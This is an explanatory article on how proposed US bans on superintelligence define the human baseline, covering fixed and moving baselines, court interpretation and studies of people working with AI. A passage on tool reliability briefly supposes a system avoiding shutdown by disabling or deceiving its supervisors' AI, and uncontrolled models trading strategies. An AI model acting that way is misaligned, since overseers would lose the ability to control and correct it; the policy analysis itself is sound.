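# Fixed-date and moving human baselines in a legal definition of superintelligence

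## The human comparison in proposed bans on superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at most or nearly all intellectual work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that would equal human reasoning. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and members of the United States Congress have proposed banning superintelligence. A ban has to specify what developers may not build, and most of the proposals do this by comparing systems with people and banning those that outperform them.

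The human baseline is the human performance with which a statute compares an AI system. It can change because people get more done with AI tools, lose skills they no longer practise, and may find ways to enhance their abilities. A ban therefore has to state which people it means, at which date and with which tools, or leave a court to decide. A fixed-date baseline uses the people and tools of a single reference date until the legislature amends the law. A moving baseline uses the people alive and the tools available at the time of testing.

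Proposed bans compare AI with people because the fear behind them is loss of control. In an interview that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont worried that a system smarter than human beings "could act independently of human control". If the danger is that a machine could outwit its supervisors, a definition needs to account for both its abilities and theirs. Intelligence also has no unit like the miles per hour used in speed limits, so a legislator can describe a level of general ability only by reference to something that has it, and people are the obvious choice.

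### How the texts word the comparison

In the best-known definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest (*Superintelligence*, 2014). He offered it tentatively, for a philosophical argument about a very large gap between such an intellect and humans, so it hardly mattered which humans he meant.

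The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A draft bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes that demand. The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban in those terms would begin to apply late, because "all humans" includes the best person alive at each task and "essentially all" allows very few exceptions.

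The two American bills set the bar lower. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them. It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". And it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control. Performing at least as well as people is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

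S. 2938 would not ban superintelligence either. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require the developers of the largest systems to take part, and fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of superintelligence mainly guides the programme's work, which includes helping Congress judge how likely such a system is and developing options to prevent one.

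A year later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a prohibition, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced three weeks afterwards. They have described the human comparison in several ways. Their first announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Their accompanying one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, the definition in a release that the Orlando Advocate reposted was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

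Press accounts of the bill itself are closer to the wording of 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill in much the same way, with "fields" instead of "domains". These accounts do not establish whether a system that only equals people would be legal, because a journalist could easily drop the words "match or" when paraphrasing.

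The difference is large. The wording of 3 September would ban a system that matches human performance without exceeding it, which Roll Call's explanation calls AGI. Suppose a tester compares a system with people in ten domains, and the system does better in four, equally well in two and worse in four. It matches or exceeds people in six domains, which is most of them and arguably a broad range. It exceeds them in only four, so it is lawful under the wording of 23 September, at least as far as the human comparison goes.

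The Sanders-Casar definition also has an alternative limb that makes no comparison with people, under which a system with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity is superintelligence whatever its test scores. An "or" joins the two limbs, whereas an "and" joins the three characteristics in S. 2938. A system that passes the human baseline would therefore be illegal under the Sanders-Casar bill even if nobody could show that it was dangerous, so the choice of baseline matters more there. The baseline also matters for individuals, since those who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, as The Standard reports. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill bans acquiring and distributing such systems as well as developing and deploying them.

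None of the definitions specifies a date for the humans used as the comparison or mentions their tools. This is true of Bostrom's book, the Statement, the full text of S. 2938, and the sponsors' summary and releases for the Sanders-Casar bill. Press accounts of that bill's text don't report a date or tools either.

Both bills provide for change in other sections. They use computing power to identify "advanced" AI systems, a wider class than superintelligence that would face testing or a temporary pause. In Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, the threshold is more than 10^26 operations in training, and the Secretary of Energy may propose a replacement, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. In the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill, the figure is 10^25, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year, as The Standard reports.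 S. 2938 also allows for change in its definition of a foreign adversary, which refers to a list in federal regulations "or successor regulations", but its definition of superintelligence has no such clause.

A law could use computing power as its measure instead, since an inspector can count operations from a developer's records without testing people. But computing power is only an input, and as algorithms improve, a developer can get more ability out of the same number of operations. S. 2938 would require the Secretary to propose strategies that take account of such improvements. A law could also name the dangerous abilities directly. The Sanders-Casar bill does some of this with its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A British bill defines superintelligence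 without any human comparison.

A statute that bans superintelligence will depend on its definition of the term, because the name alone will not make clear what is banned. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because, he said, the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. If federal agencies follow that instruction, the term will appear in official papers about ordinary chatbots.

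### Where the bills stand

No American statute contains any of these definitions. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the older Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

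All three bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, but in a friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda on its first day in control. In December, however, Lau and colleagues still found it unclear what shape AI legislation would take. Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Enactment in 2027 therefore looks unlikely without substantial Republican support. Reintroducing the bills would still give the sponsors a chance to add what their published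 definitions lack.

### What a human baseline consists of

To apply any of these definitions, a tester needs to know the people, tools, date and tasks that make up the human baseline, and the margin, which is how far above that baseline a system must score before the ban applies.

"Human performance" could mean that of the median adult, a typical member of the profession that does the work, the best individual in the world, or a team. These baselines can differ widely. The median adult cannot translate a contract from Finnish into Korean, so almost any translation program exceeds that baseline, but a professional translator is harder to outperform, and the best translator alive is harder still. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to "all humans", which points to the best performer. The American bills use only the word "human", so a tester could defend more than one of these readings.

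Tools raise a similar difficulty, because whether people count as assisted or unassisted depends on which tools count as AI. S. 2938 defines AI broadly enough to include software that makes predictions or recommendations from data, which arguably covers route planners and spam filters. A tester who removed all such software would be measuring people in conditions that few of them have worked in for years. A tester who removed only chatbots would still have to decide whether to allow a search engine that includes a language model.

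The reference date determines which generation of people a tester should measure and, if they may use tools, which versions of those tools. A drafter could set separate dates for people and tools, for instance by giving people living in 2035 the software of 2026, but would need a particular reason to do so. If a statute has no reference date, the baseline can drift, meaning that it changes without any legislator deciding that it should.

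The statute or the tester needs a task basket, a weighted set of tasks on which to compare people and systems. The phrase "most domains" suggests counting the domains in which a system exceeds people, and that count depends on how finely the basket divides human activity. A system that excels at mathematics gains one point if mathematics is a single domain, but four if algebra, geometry, statistics and logic are listed separately. Averaging scores across the basket can also give a different answer from counting. If people score 60 in each of three equally weighted domains, a system that scores 90, 55 and 55 has a higher average, about 67, but exceeds people in only one domain.

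Bostrom's "greatly" and the Statement's "significantly" both require a margin above the human baseline, but neither gives a figure. The word "exceeds" in the Sanders-Casar release implies a margin of zero. This is precise but awkward to apply, because human scores vary from one sample of people to the next. A system close to the baseline could be lawful or unlawful depending on which people were tested.

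### Four baselines and one test

With those five things in place, the test fits on one line. The ban applies if

S > B × (1 + m)

where S is the score of the system under test on the task basket, B is the score of the people in the baseline on the same basket, and m is the margin as a fraction. If people score 60 and the margin is 10 per cent, the ban applies above 66. For "match or exceed", m is zero and the sign becomes ≥. For "most domains", the tester applies the formula in each domain separately and asks whether it holds in more than half of them.

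The formula needs a scale that extends far enough above human performance. If people already answer 95 per cent of the questions in an examination correctly, a margin of 10 per cent puts the threshold at 104.5 per cent, and the ban could never apply to any system. A drafter can avoid this by measuring something with no upper limit, such as the amount of work of a given quality that people or systems complete in a day.

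Whatever numbers go into the formula, a lower human baseline makes the ban apply sooner and to weaker systems. A developer who wants room to build will therefore prefer a baseline of the strongest people using the best tools, while a supporter of an early ban will prefer one of people working without AI.

Combining the choice of date with the choice of tools gives four baselines. In the table, the fixed-date baselines use a reference date in 2026, the test takes place in 2031, and the margin is 10 per cent. The scores are made up, on a scale with no upper limit. They are based on the assumption that by 2031 people without AI have lost some skill and people with AI have gained from better tools.

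| Baseline | People and tools | Human score (B) | Ban applies above | A system scoring 80 in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date, unassisted | People of 2026 without AI | 60 | 66 | Prohibited |
| Fixed-date, assisted | People of 2026 with the AI tools of 2026 | 75 | 82.5 | Lawful |
| Moving, unassisted | People of 2031 without AI | 54 | 59.4 | Prohibited |
| Moving, assisted | People of 2031 with the AI tools of 2031 | 95 | 104.5 | Lawful |

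A system scoring 80 is illegal under an unassisted baseline and lawful under an assisted one, whether the baseline is fixed or moving. At other scores, the date can matter. A system scoring 62 is illegal only under the moving unassisted baseline, because people have lost skill and that threshold has fallen below 62. A system scoring 90 is illegal under the fixed-date assisted baseline but lawful under the moving assisted one, because people score higher with the tools of 2031.

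Moving baselines can also change the legal status of a system that has not changed, which matters for a ban with criminal penalties. Under the moving unassisted baseline, the system scoring 62 would have been lawful in 2026, when the threshold was 66, but illegal by 2031, even if its owner had only kept it running. Sanders and Casar want their new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would then include this system. The moving assisted baseline can instead make a prohibited system lawful. Its threshold rises from 82.5 to 104.5 over the same period, so a system scoring 90 would be prohibited in 2026 and lawful in 2031. The sponsors' published definitions are compatible with all four baselines.

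## How a court would read a ban that gives no date

If Congress enacted the Sanders-Casar definition as published, and a prosecutor charged a developer whose system outperforms some people but not others, the judge would have to choose a human baseline because the statute would not supply one. Courts have rules for applying old words to new facts, and criminal law adds further limits.

### American courts

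American judges start from the rule that a statute's words keep the ordinary meaning they had when Congress enacted them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), a trucking company wanted to force a driver, Oliveira, into private arbitration under a 1925 Act. The Act exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers, and the company argued that Oliveira had no such contract because he was an independent contractor. Many lawyers today would read the phrase that way, but the Court found from the dictionaries, cases and statutes of the period that in 1925 it usually meant any agreement to perform work, so the exemption covered him. The Court reasoned that judges who gave old words new meanings would risk amending legislation without Congress and upsetting the expectations of people who had relied on the settled meaning.

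A fixed meaning can still have new applications. A year earlier, in *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the Court considered a 1937 railway pensions tax on "any form of money remuneration". It held by five votes to four that stock options were not money, because in 1937 money ordinarily meant a medium of exchange. The majority added that what serves as a medium of exchange can change, so electronic wage payments would count even if they were uncommon in 1937. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented over stock options but also thought that new things could become money. He noted that cowrie shells were once money and no longer are, and that employers may one day pay wages in Bitcoin.

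Both sides in a superintelligence case could accept this rule and still disagree about the baseline. One lawyer would argue that "human cognitive performance" means how well human beings think, and that the current level is a fact to be measured, like what people currently accept as money. If scores fall, the phrase applies differently but its meaning hasn't changed. The other would reply that Congress meant the particular level its members saw around them, and that using a lower one would change the rule. Ordinary language allows both readings. A building code that required doorways to be taller than the average adult would naturally change with the height of adults, while one that required seven-foot doorways would set a fixed height, even though the foot is named after a part of the body.

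The two precedents don't settle the matter. In each, the judges asked whether something belonged to a class: whether stock options were money, or whether Oliveira's agreement was a contract of employment. The people of 2035 will indisputably be human, but they may perform better or worse than people do today, and neither decision dealt with that kind of change.

The wording gives some support to a moving baseline. A word for a class of people ordinarily covers people who join the class later, so the Act of 1925 protects workers born long after it passed. The definitions also use the present tense, which under the federal Dictionary Act includes the future unless the context indicates otherwise. But both American bills provide for revising their computing thresholds and not their definitions of superintelligence. A defendant could argue that Congress knew how to write an updating clause and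 chose not to write one for the definitions. The majority in the stock-options case drew a similar inference from the fact that Congress had taxed "money remuneration" in one Act and "all remuneration" in another. A prosecutor could answer that a description, unlike a number, doesn't need an updating clause.

Congress can also write a law for changing circumstances. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made this point in her concurrence in Oliveira's case. She cited the Sherman Antitrust Act, under which Congress expected what counts as a "restraint of trade" to change. A permanent ban on superintelligence could be another such law. On the text alone, a court seems slightly more likely to adopt a moving baseline than a fixed one, but careful judges could easily disagree.

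### British courts

A British court reading a similar definition would start from a presumption more favourable to change, that a statute is "always speaking". Hamblen and Burrows (2023) explained in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* that this means courts generally interpret a statute in light of later changes in technology, science, social attitudes and law, including changes nobody could have foreseen. The exception is a provision whose words, context and purpose clearly tie it to a historic meaning.

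The usual example is *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). A 1990 Act regulated the creation of human embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as a live one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later developed a way to create embryos without fertilisation. The House of Lords held that the Act covered these too, reading the words about fertilisation as a rule about timing, not as part of what an embryo is.

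A divorce case, *Owens v Owens*, is closer to the problem of the human baseline. The court had to decide whether a wife could "reasonably be expected" to live with her husband, under a test dating from 1969. Hamblen and Burrows recount that the Court of Appeal applied the standards of a person in 2017, imagining a bus passenger with an electronic travel card instead of a paper ticket. The parallel is incomplete because reasonableness is a value judgement, whereas a score on a reasoning test is a measurement.

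The presumption also has limits. In the News Corp case, a publisher claimed that the digital editions of its newspapers should be free of value added tax, like the printed ones. European law had prevented Britain from extending that exemption beyond its scope on 31 December 1975. The court rejected the claim because it found that a newspaper on that date was defined by being printed and readable without a separate device. Even with a fixed date, the judges had to decide which features of a newspaper mattered. A court applying a 2026 baseline would have to decide the same about people's tools.

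Hamblen and Burrows also relied on an older opinion by Lord Wilberforce, who thought courts should hesitate to extend an Act designed to be restrictive, or to apply it to something different "in kind or dimension" from its original subject. He also thought they may not fill gaps by guessing what Parliament would have done. People who have gradually lost some reasoning skill are still the same kind of subject, but people with brain implants might not be. A British court could therefore adjust the human baseline for the lost skill but refuse to adjust it for the implants.

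Lord Leggatt, who agreed with the result, thought the presumption too general to be useful. He would have courts apply current values and science, keep the original meanings of words, and treat new technology as a neutral factor. A decline in human skill fits none of these categories well, so under his approach the answer would depend on the statute's language and purpose. *Zero-rating and digital newspapers* (2023), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the case casts some doubt on the scope of the doctrine. A British drafter who wants a moving baseline should therefore write one into the statute.

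### Whether "human" means a person without AI

The definitions contrast an AI system with humans, which favours comparing the system with people working without AI. Similarly, a motorcyclist does not refute the claim that cheetahs outrun humans. Courts also avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, and the ban would cover hardly any system if people could use the one under test, because they could copy its answers and would rarely do worse than it did. However, this second argument excludes only that system and others about as good, so it would still allow people to use older, weaker AI.

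A developer's lawyer could start with the phrase "performance and capabilities". Judges try to give each word in a statute some effect. If capabilities are what people are able to do, performance may be what they achieve in practice, and many people now achieve it with AI. The rule that words keep the meaning they had at enactment would then help the developer, since a ban passed in 2027 would describe people who already used AI.

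Existing AI laws give a court little help in deciding whether "human" means a human working without AI. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that California and New York have both passed laws covering AI conduct that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if "committed by a human". In those laws, "human" does not imply working without AI, because a person who uses a chatbot to write an extortion letter is still a human committing extortion. But whether conduct is criminal seldom depends on the tools used, whereas the result of a performance test changes with the tools.

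The purpose of keeping AI under control favours comparing AI with people who use AI tools if supervisors will have reliable ones, and with unassisted people otherwise. Without evidence on whether supervisors will have them, most judges would probably take "human" to mean a person without AI who may still use paper or a calculator. Combined with the slight preference for a moving baseline, this reading gives a moving baseline of unassisted people, which also causes the most trouble in a criminal court.

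### Fair notice, vagueness and lenity

The American Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they may not do. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, judges strike down a criminal law that doesn't give this notice or is so vague that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that increased prison terms for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury" as a violent felony. Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Court held that the clause was too vague because it combined uncertainty about how to estimate the risk with uncertainty about how much risk was enough.

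A ban with no baseline would similarly require the judge to imagine a standard human, with unspecified tools and from an unspecified date, and then decide in how many domains a system must exceed that person. A prosecutor would point out that *Johnson* did not cast doubt on laws that apply a qualitative standard to real conduct, and that juries regularly compare defendants with a reasonable person. The case would also concern a real system with real scores.

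That reply works well for extreme cases. A system that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything, whatever tools they use, exceeds every plausible baseline, and its developer could hardly claim to be surprised. A developer whose system scores 80 in the earlier table would have a much better argument, because that system is legal under two baselines and illegal under the other two. A court might therefore uphold the ban and dismiss only the borderline prosecution.

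Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve a criminal statute's remaining ambiguity in the defendant's favour. They disagree about how much ambiguity the rule requires, and most turn to it only after trying the other methods of interpretation. The most lenient reading of a human baseline is the one with the highest threshold, since it prohibits the fewest systems. A fixed date gives a higher threshold if unassisted skills are falling, while a moving assisted baseline gives the highest threshold in the earlier table if people's tools are improving. A court could therefore read a statute that gives no date as the weakest of the four bans, though its sponsors presumably want a stronger one.

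British courts also read penal statutes strictly, but have often applied them to new facts. In 1879 a court held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against furious driving, though another soon afterwards held that it was not one for a road toll. Lord Leggatt cites a later judge's explanation that a law protecting the public, unlike a taxing law, deserves a wide scope. In 1998 the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act could include psychiatric illness. A ban on superintelligence protects the public, so strict reading might help a British developer less than lenity would help an American one.

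The Sanders-Casar bill requires recklessness for imprisonment, which would protect some developers. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A developer who had tested people carefully but underestimated how far their scores had fallen would have made a mistake of fact, and might not be reckless. One who had tested against the wrong baseline would have misunderstood the law, which is usually no defence.

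### A model that becomes illegal without changing

The invented scores in the earlier table show how these rules would work together. A developer trains a model in 2027 that scores 62, and never alters it. If people's unassisted scores fall steadily, the moving threshold drops by 1.32 points a year, from 66 in 2026 to 59.4 in 2031. The model becomes illegal in early 2029, when the threshold reaches 62.

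Whether anyone has committed an offence depends on what they did and when. Developing the model would not be an offence, because the developer finished it in 2027, when it was below the threshold. The Constitution forbids Congress to pass ex post facto laws, including laws that punish conduct that was innocent at the time. That clause restrains new laws, and this law has not changed, but a court would reach the same result by asking whether the model was a superintelligence when the developer built it. Further training in 2030 would be a new act of development.

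Deployment is different because each day the company runs the model after early 2029 is new conduct, so punishing it would not be retroactive. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed Georgia to enforce a ban on possessing alcohol against a man who had bought his before the ban, because the offence was continuing to possess it. The serious objection to prosecuting deployment is lack of notice. The man in *Samuels* could read Georgia's law, but no public event would mark the day when human performance dropped below the critical level, and the company might not learn of the drop until it was indicted.

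Possession would probably not be an offence, since press accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill list only developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. A company that stopped running the model in 2028 but kept a copy would have done none of these since the threshold fell, although the new department could still seek the copy's destruction. A customer who bought a copy in 2030 would have acquired a prohibited system. The developer could lawfully have published the model in 2027, but people who ran their own copies after early 2029 would be deploying it illegally.

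A fixed-date baseline would remove most of this problem, but the definition published by Sanders and Casar also includes a system that someone "can easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. Methods of modifying models improve, so a model that was hard to upgrade in 2027 could be easy to upgrade in 2031. It could then become illegal even if neither the model nor the human baseline had changed.

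### Publishing the figure in advance

An official figure would answer most of the criminal-law objections to a moving baseline. Suppose a department tests a representative sample of people every January and publishes a threshold that applies from the following January. On the same invented scores, it would announce a threshold of about 60.7 in January 2030. The developer would then have until January 2031 to withdraw the model or reduce its abilities. The same threshold would apply to everyone, and no one would have to guess which people a court might choose for the comparison.

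The department would have to publish its method, including the test conditions and the kinds of task, along with the figure, because a developer cannot use a threshold of 60.7 unless it can score its own system on the same scale. The department would also need clear authority from Congress. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts have not deferred to an agency merely because its reading of an ambiguous statute is reasonable. If the department published its figure only as guidance on the word "human", a judge could reject it and choose another baseline. The statute would therefore have to make exceeding the published figure part of the offence, which raises a separate question about how much lawmaking Congress may delegate.

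With that authority and a year's warning, a moving baseline could probably survive challenges based on notice, vagueness and retroactivity. Owners could still complain that they had to retire a harmless model because other people had lost skills, but that is a policy argument for Congress to weigh before choosing a moving baseline.

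## Comparing AI with people who use AI

A court would probably take "human" to mean a person working without AI, but a legislature could define it as a person working with AI. The argument for doing so is that a system is dangerous when it has a large advantage over the people who must check its work or resist it. Those people will use AI too, and their tools will improve. On this view, the law should compare each new system with people using the AI available at the time, which is a moving assisted baseline.

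Suppose that by 2035 every bank uses AI that finds and repairs flaws in its software within minutes. A hacking system that could have robbed any bank in 2026 might then achieve very little, and banning it would do little to protect anyone. The same reasoning appears in debates about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each release with existing tools, because a model adds little risk if it only does what cheap, accessible tools already do.

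### Whether danger depends on relative ability

The idea that danger lies in an advantage over other people fits hacking better than biological weapons. Attackers and defenders of computer systems use much the same skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find unknown software flaws, which lets defenders patch them early. Attackers can use the same agents, and the report says it is uncertain which side will gain more. In biology, it cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A new disease could spread even if hospitals had AI as capable as the AI that designed it, because testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes months. For such weapons, the law needs to limit what a system can do, regardless of what tools other people have.

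A system can add to the danger even if it is no better than existing tools. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. Terrorists may not know which existing model would help them most, or may find it awkward to switch to it. They may also do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either one alone.

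A performance gap also doesn't reliably show who can supervise whom. A mathematician can often check a proof that she could not have found, so a system may outperform its supervisors and still be easy to supervise. Conversely, a programmer who writes excellent software may miss a deliberately hidden flaw. A legislator who wants the human baseline to measure control should therefore include checking and resisting AI in the task basket, along with ordinary work.

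### Whether tools will help the people who need them

Supervisors at a large AI company will surely have good AI tools. A rural hospital or a small water company may have older ones or none, although either could be attacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to prepare society for harm from AI as uneven and largely untested. A statute that compared AI systems with people who have good AI tools would overstate how well such hospitals and water companies can defend themselves.

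AI tools could also fail when people most need them. A system trying to avoid being shut down might disable its supervisors' AI or feed it false information. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility of several uncontrolled models deliberately exchanging code and strategies. Supervisors who couldn't rely on their AI would have only their own abilities, so an unassisted baseline would give a better idea of their chances.

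Even a reliable tool may not improve the person who uses it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, discuss the difference between enhancing people and giving them tools. A calculator multiplies large numbers for its user, whose own mathematical ability stays the same. Erler and Müller acknowledge that the extended mind thesis, which holds that a device can form part of a person's mind, may challenge this distinction. Whether a calculator enhances its user or is only a tool hardly matters, because everyone can trust its answer. But a supervisor whose AI assistant rates another system as safe still has to decide whether to trust the assistant, and asking the assistant doesn't help.

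The case for an assisted baseline is therefore strongest where supervisors have reliable tools that are independent of the system under test. Without that independence, the comparison also fails logically.

### Why people cannot use the system under test

Suppose a statute compares a system with the best performer among people who may use any AI available on the day of the test, including the system itself. The system scores S on the task basket. Anyone who submits its answers unchanged also scores S, so the best person's score, B, is at least S. For any margin m of zero or more,

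B × (1 + m) ≥ B ≥ S

and the condition for the ban, S > B × (1 + m), can never hold. The statute would prohibit nothing, even if a system could do a decade of research in an afternoon.

If the statute says "match or exceed", as S. 2938 does, and has no margin, the ban applies when S equals B, which happens when nobody can improve on the system's answers. That is a reasonable idea of superintelligence but a fragile legal test, because one person correcting one answer would make the system lawful.

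The proof assumes that copying takes no extra time. If the test counts the work finished in a day, people who copy by hand will fall behind the system, although people who let it submit its own work will not. The proof also assumes that the system gives everyone the same answers. Its most important assumptions are that someone in the comparison group copies the system and that the law counts the best performer instead of the average. Experiments on people who work with AI suggest that many of them would do worse than a person who copied its answers.

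### How people perform with AI in practice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People using AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

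The shortfall came from tasks at which the AI was stronger, where people using AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. On tasks at which people were stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks that used the same interface and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. A superintelligence would be stronger than people at most tasks, so the hotel reviews are the closer parallel.

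Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots, but a newer review found the same problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in their earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about how people can supervise AI, notes that the earlier review had found no overall effect in either direction when it looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

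That last figure is uncertain. Few experimenters had tested the AI alone, so it comes from only 171 of the review's 1,955 measured effects, and the results varied widely. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Both reviews also set a slightly unfair standard, because the better of two measured scores tends to be the one that chance has favoured. Even so, two almost separate bodies of research both suggest that people often fail to make full use of AI that is better than they are.

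*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), 26 were senior doctors and 24 were in training, and each had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

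GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the same cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, stresses that the trial did not test why the doctors scored lower. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage patients' care in five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that this time GPT-4 improved scores, by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), and added about two minutes to each case. An "assisted" doctor's score would therefore depend on the mix of diagnosis and management in the task basket.

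People also follow AI suggestions when they shouldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong, although more experienced radiologists were less affected. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Better tools can make users less attentive, so an assisted baseline won't necessarily rise as fast as the tools improve.

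Chess has a longer history of such teams. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were skilled at managing their programs and comparing the results. Chess programs have since become so strong that most players who overrule one make their position worse. Tournament results are weaker evidence than randomised trials, but they fit the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people help a weaker machine and hinder a stronger one.

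These findings mean that the circularity proof does not hold for a baseline of average people. Goh's doctors scored 76 with GPT-4, so a margin of 10 per cent would put the threshold for diagnosis at 83.6. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 92 on its own, which is above that threshold. If the doctors had been told to copy GPT-4's answers, they would have scored about 92, and the threshold would have risen to about 101.2, changing the model's legal status. A developer who wanted to keep its model below the threshold could therefore train the comparison group to copy the model's answers.

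### Which tools to allow

A drafter can remove the circularity by excluding the system under test from the tools people may use. This rule alone is easy to evade, because a developer could train two nearly identical systems and have people use each one when the other is tested. Excluding everything the developer has made would prevent that, but if two rivals had equally capable systems, people using one could still match the other, so both systems would be lawful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies the same uncertainty in risk assessment, where it is unclear whether a baseline should include a company's own current systems or only its competitors'. The paper also warns against counting systems that competitors are expected to build, since each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

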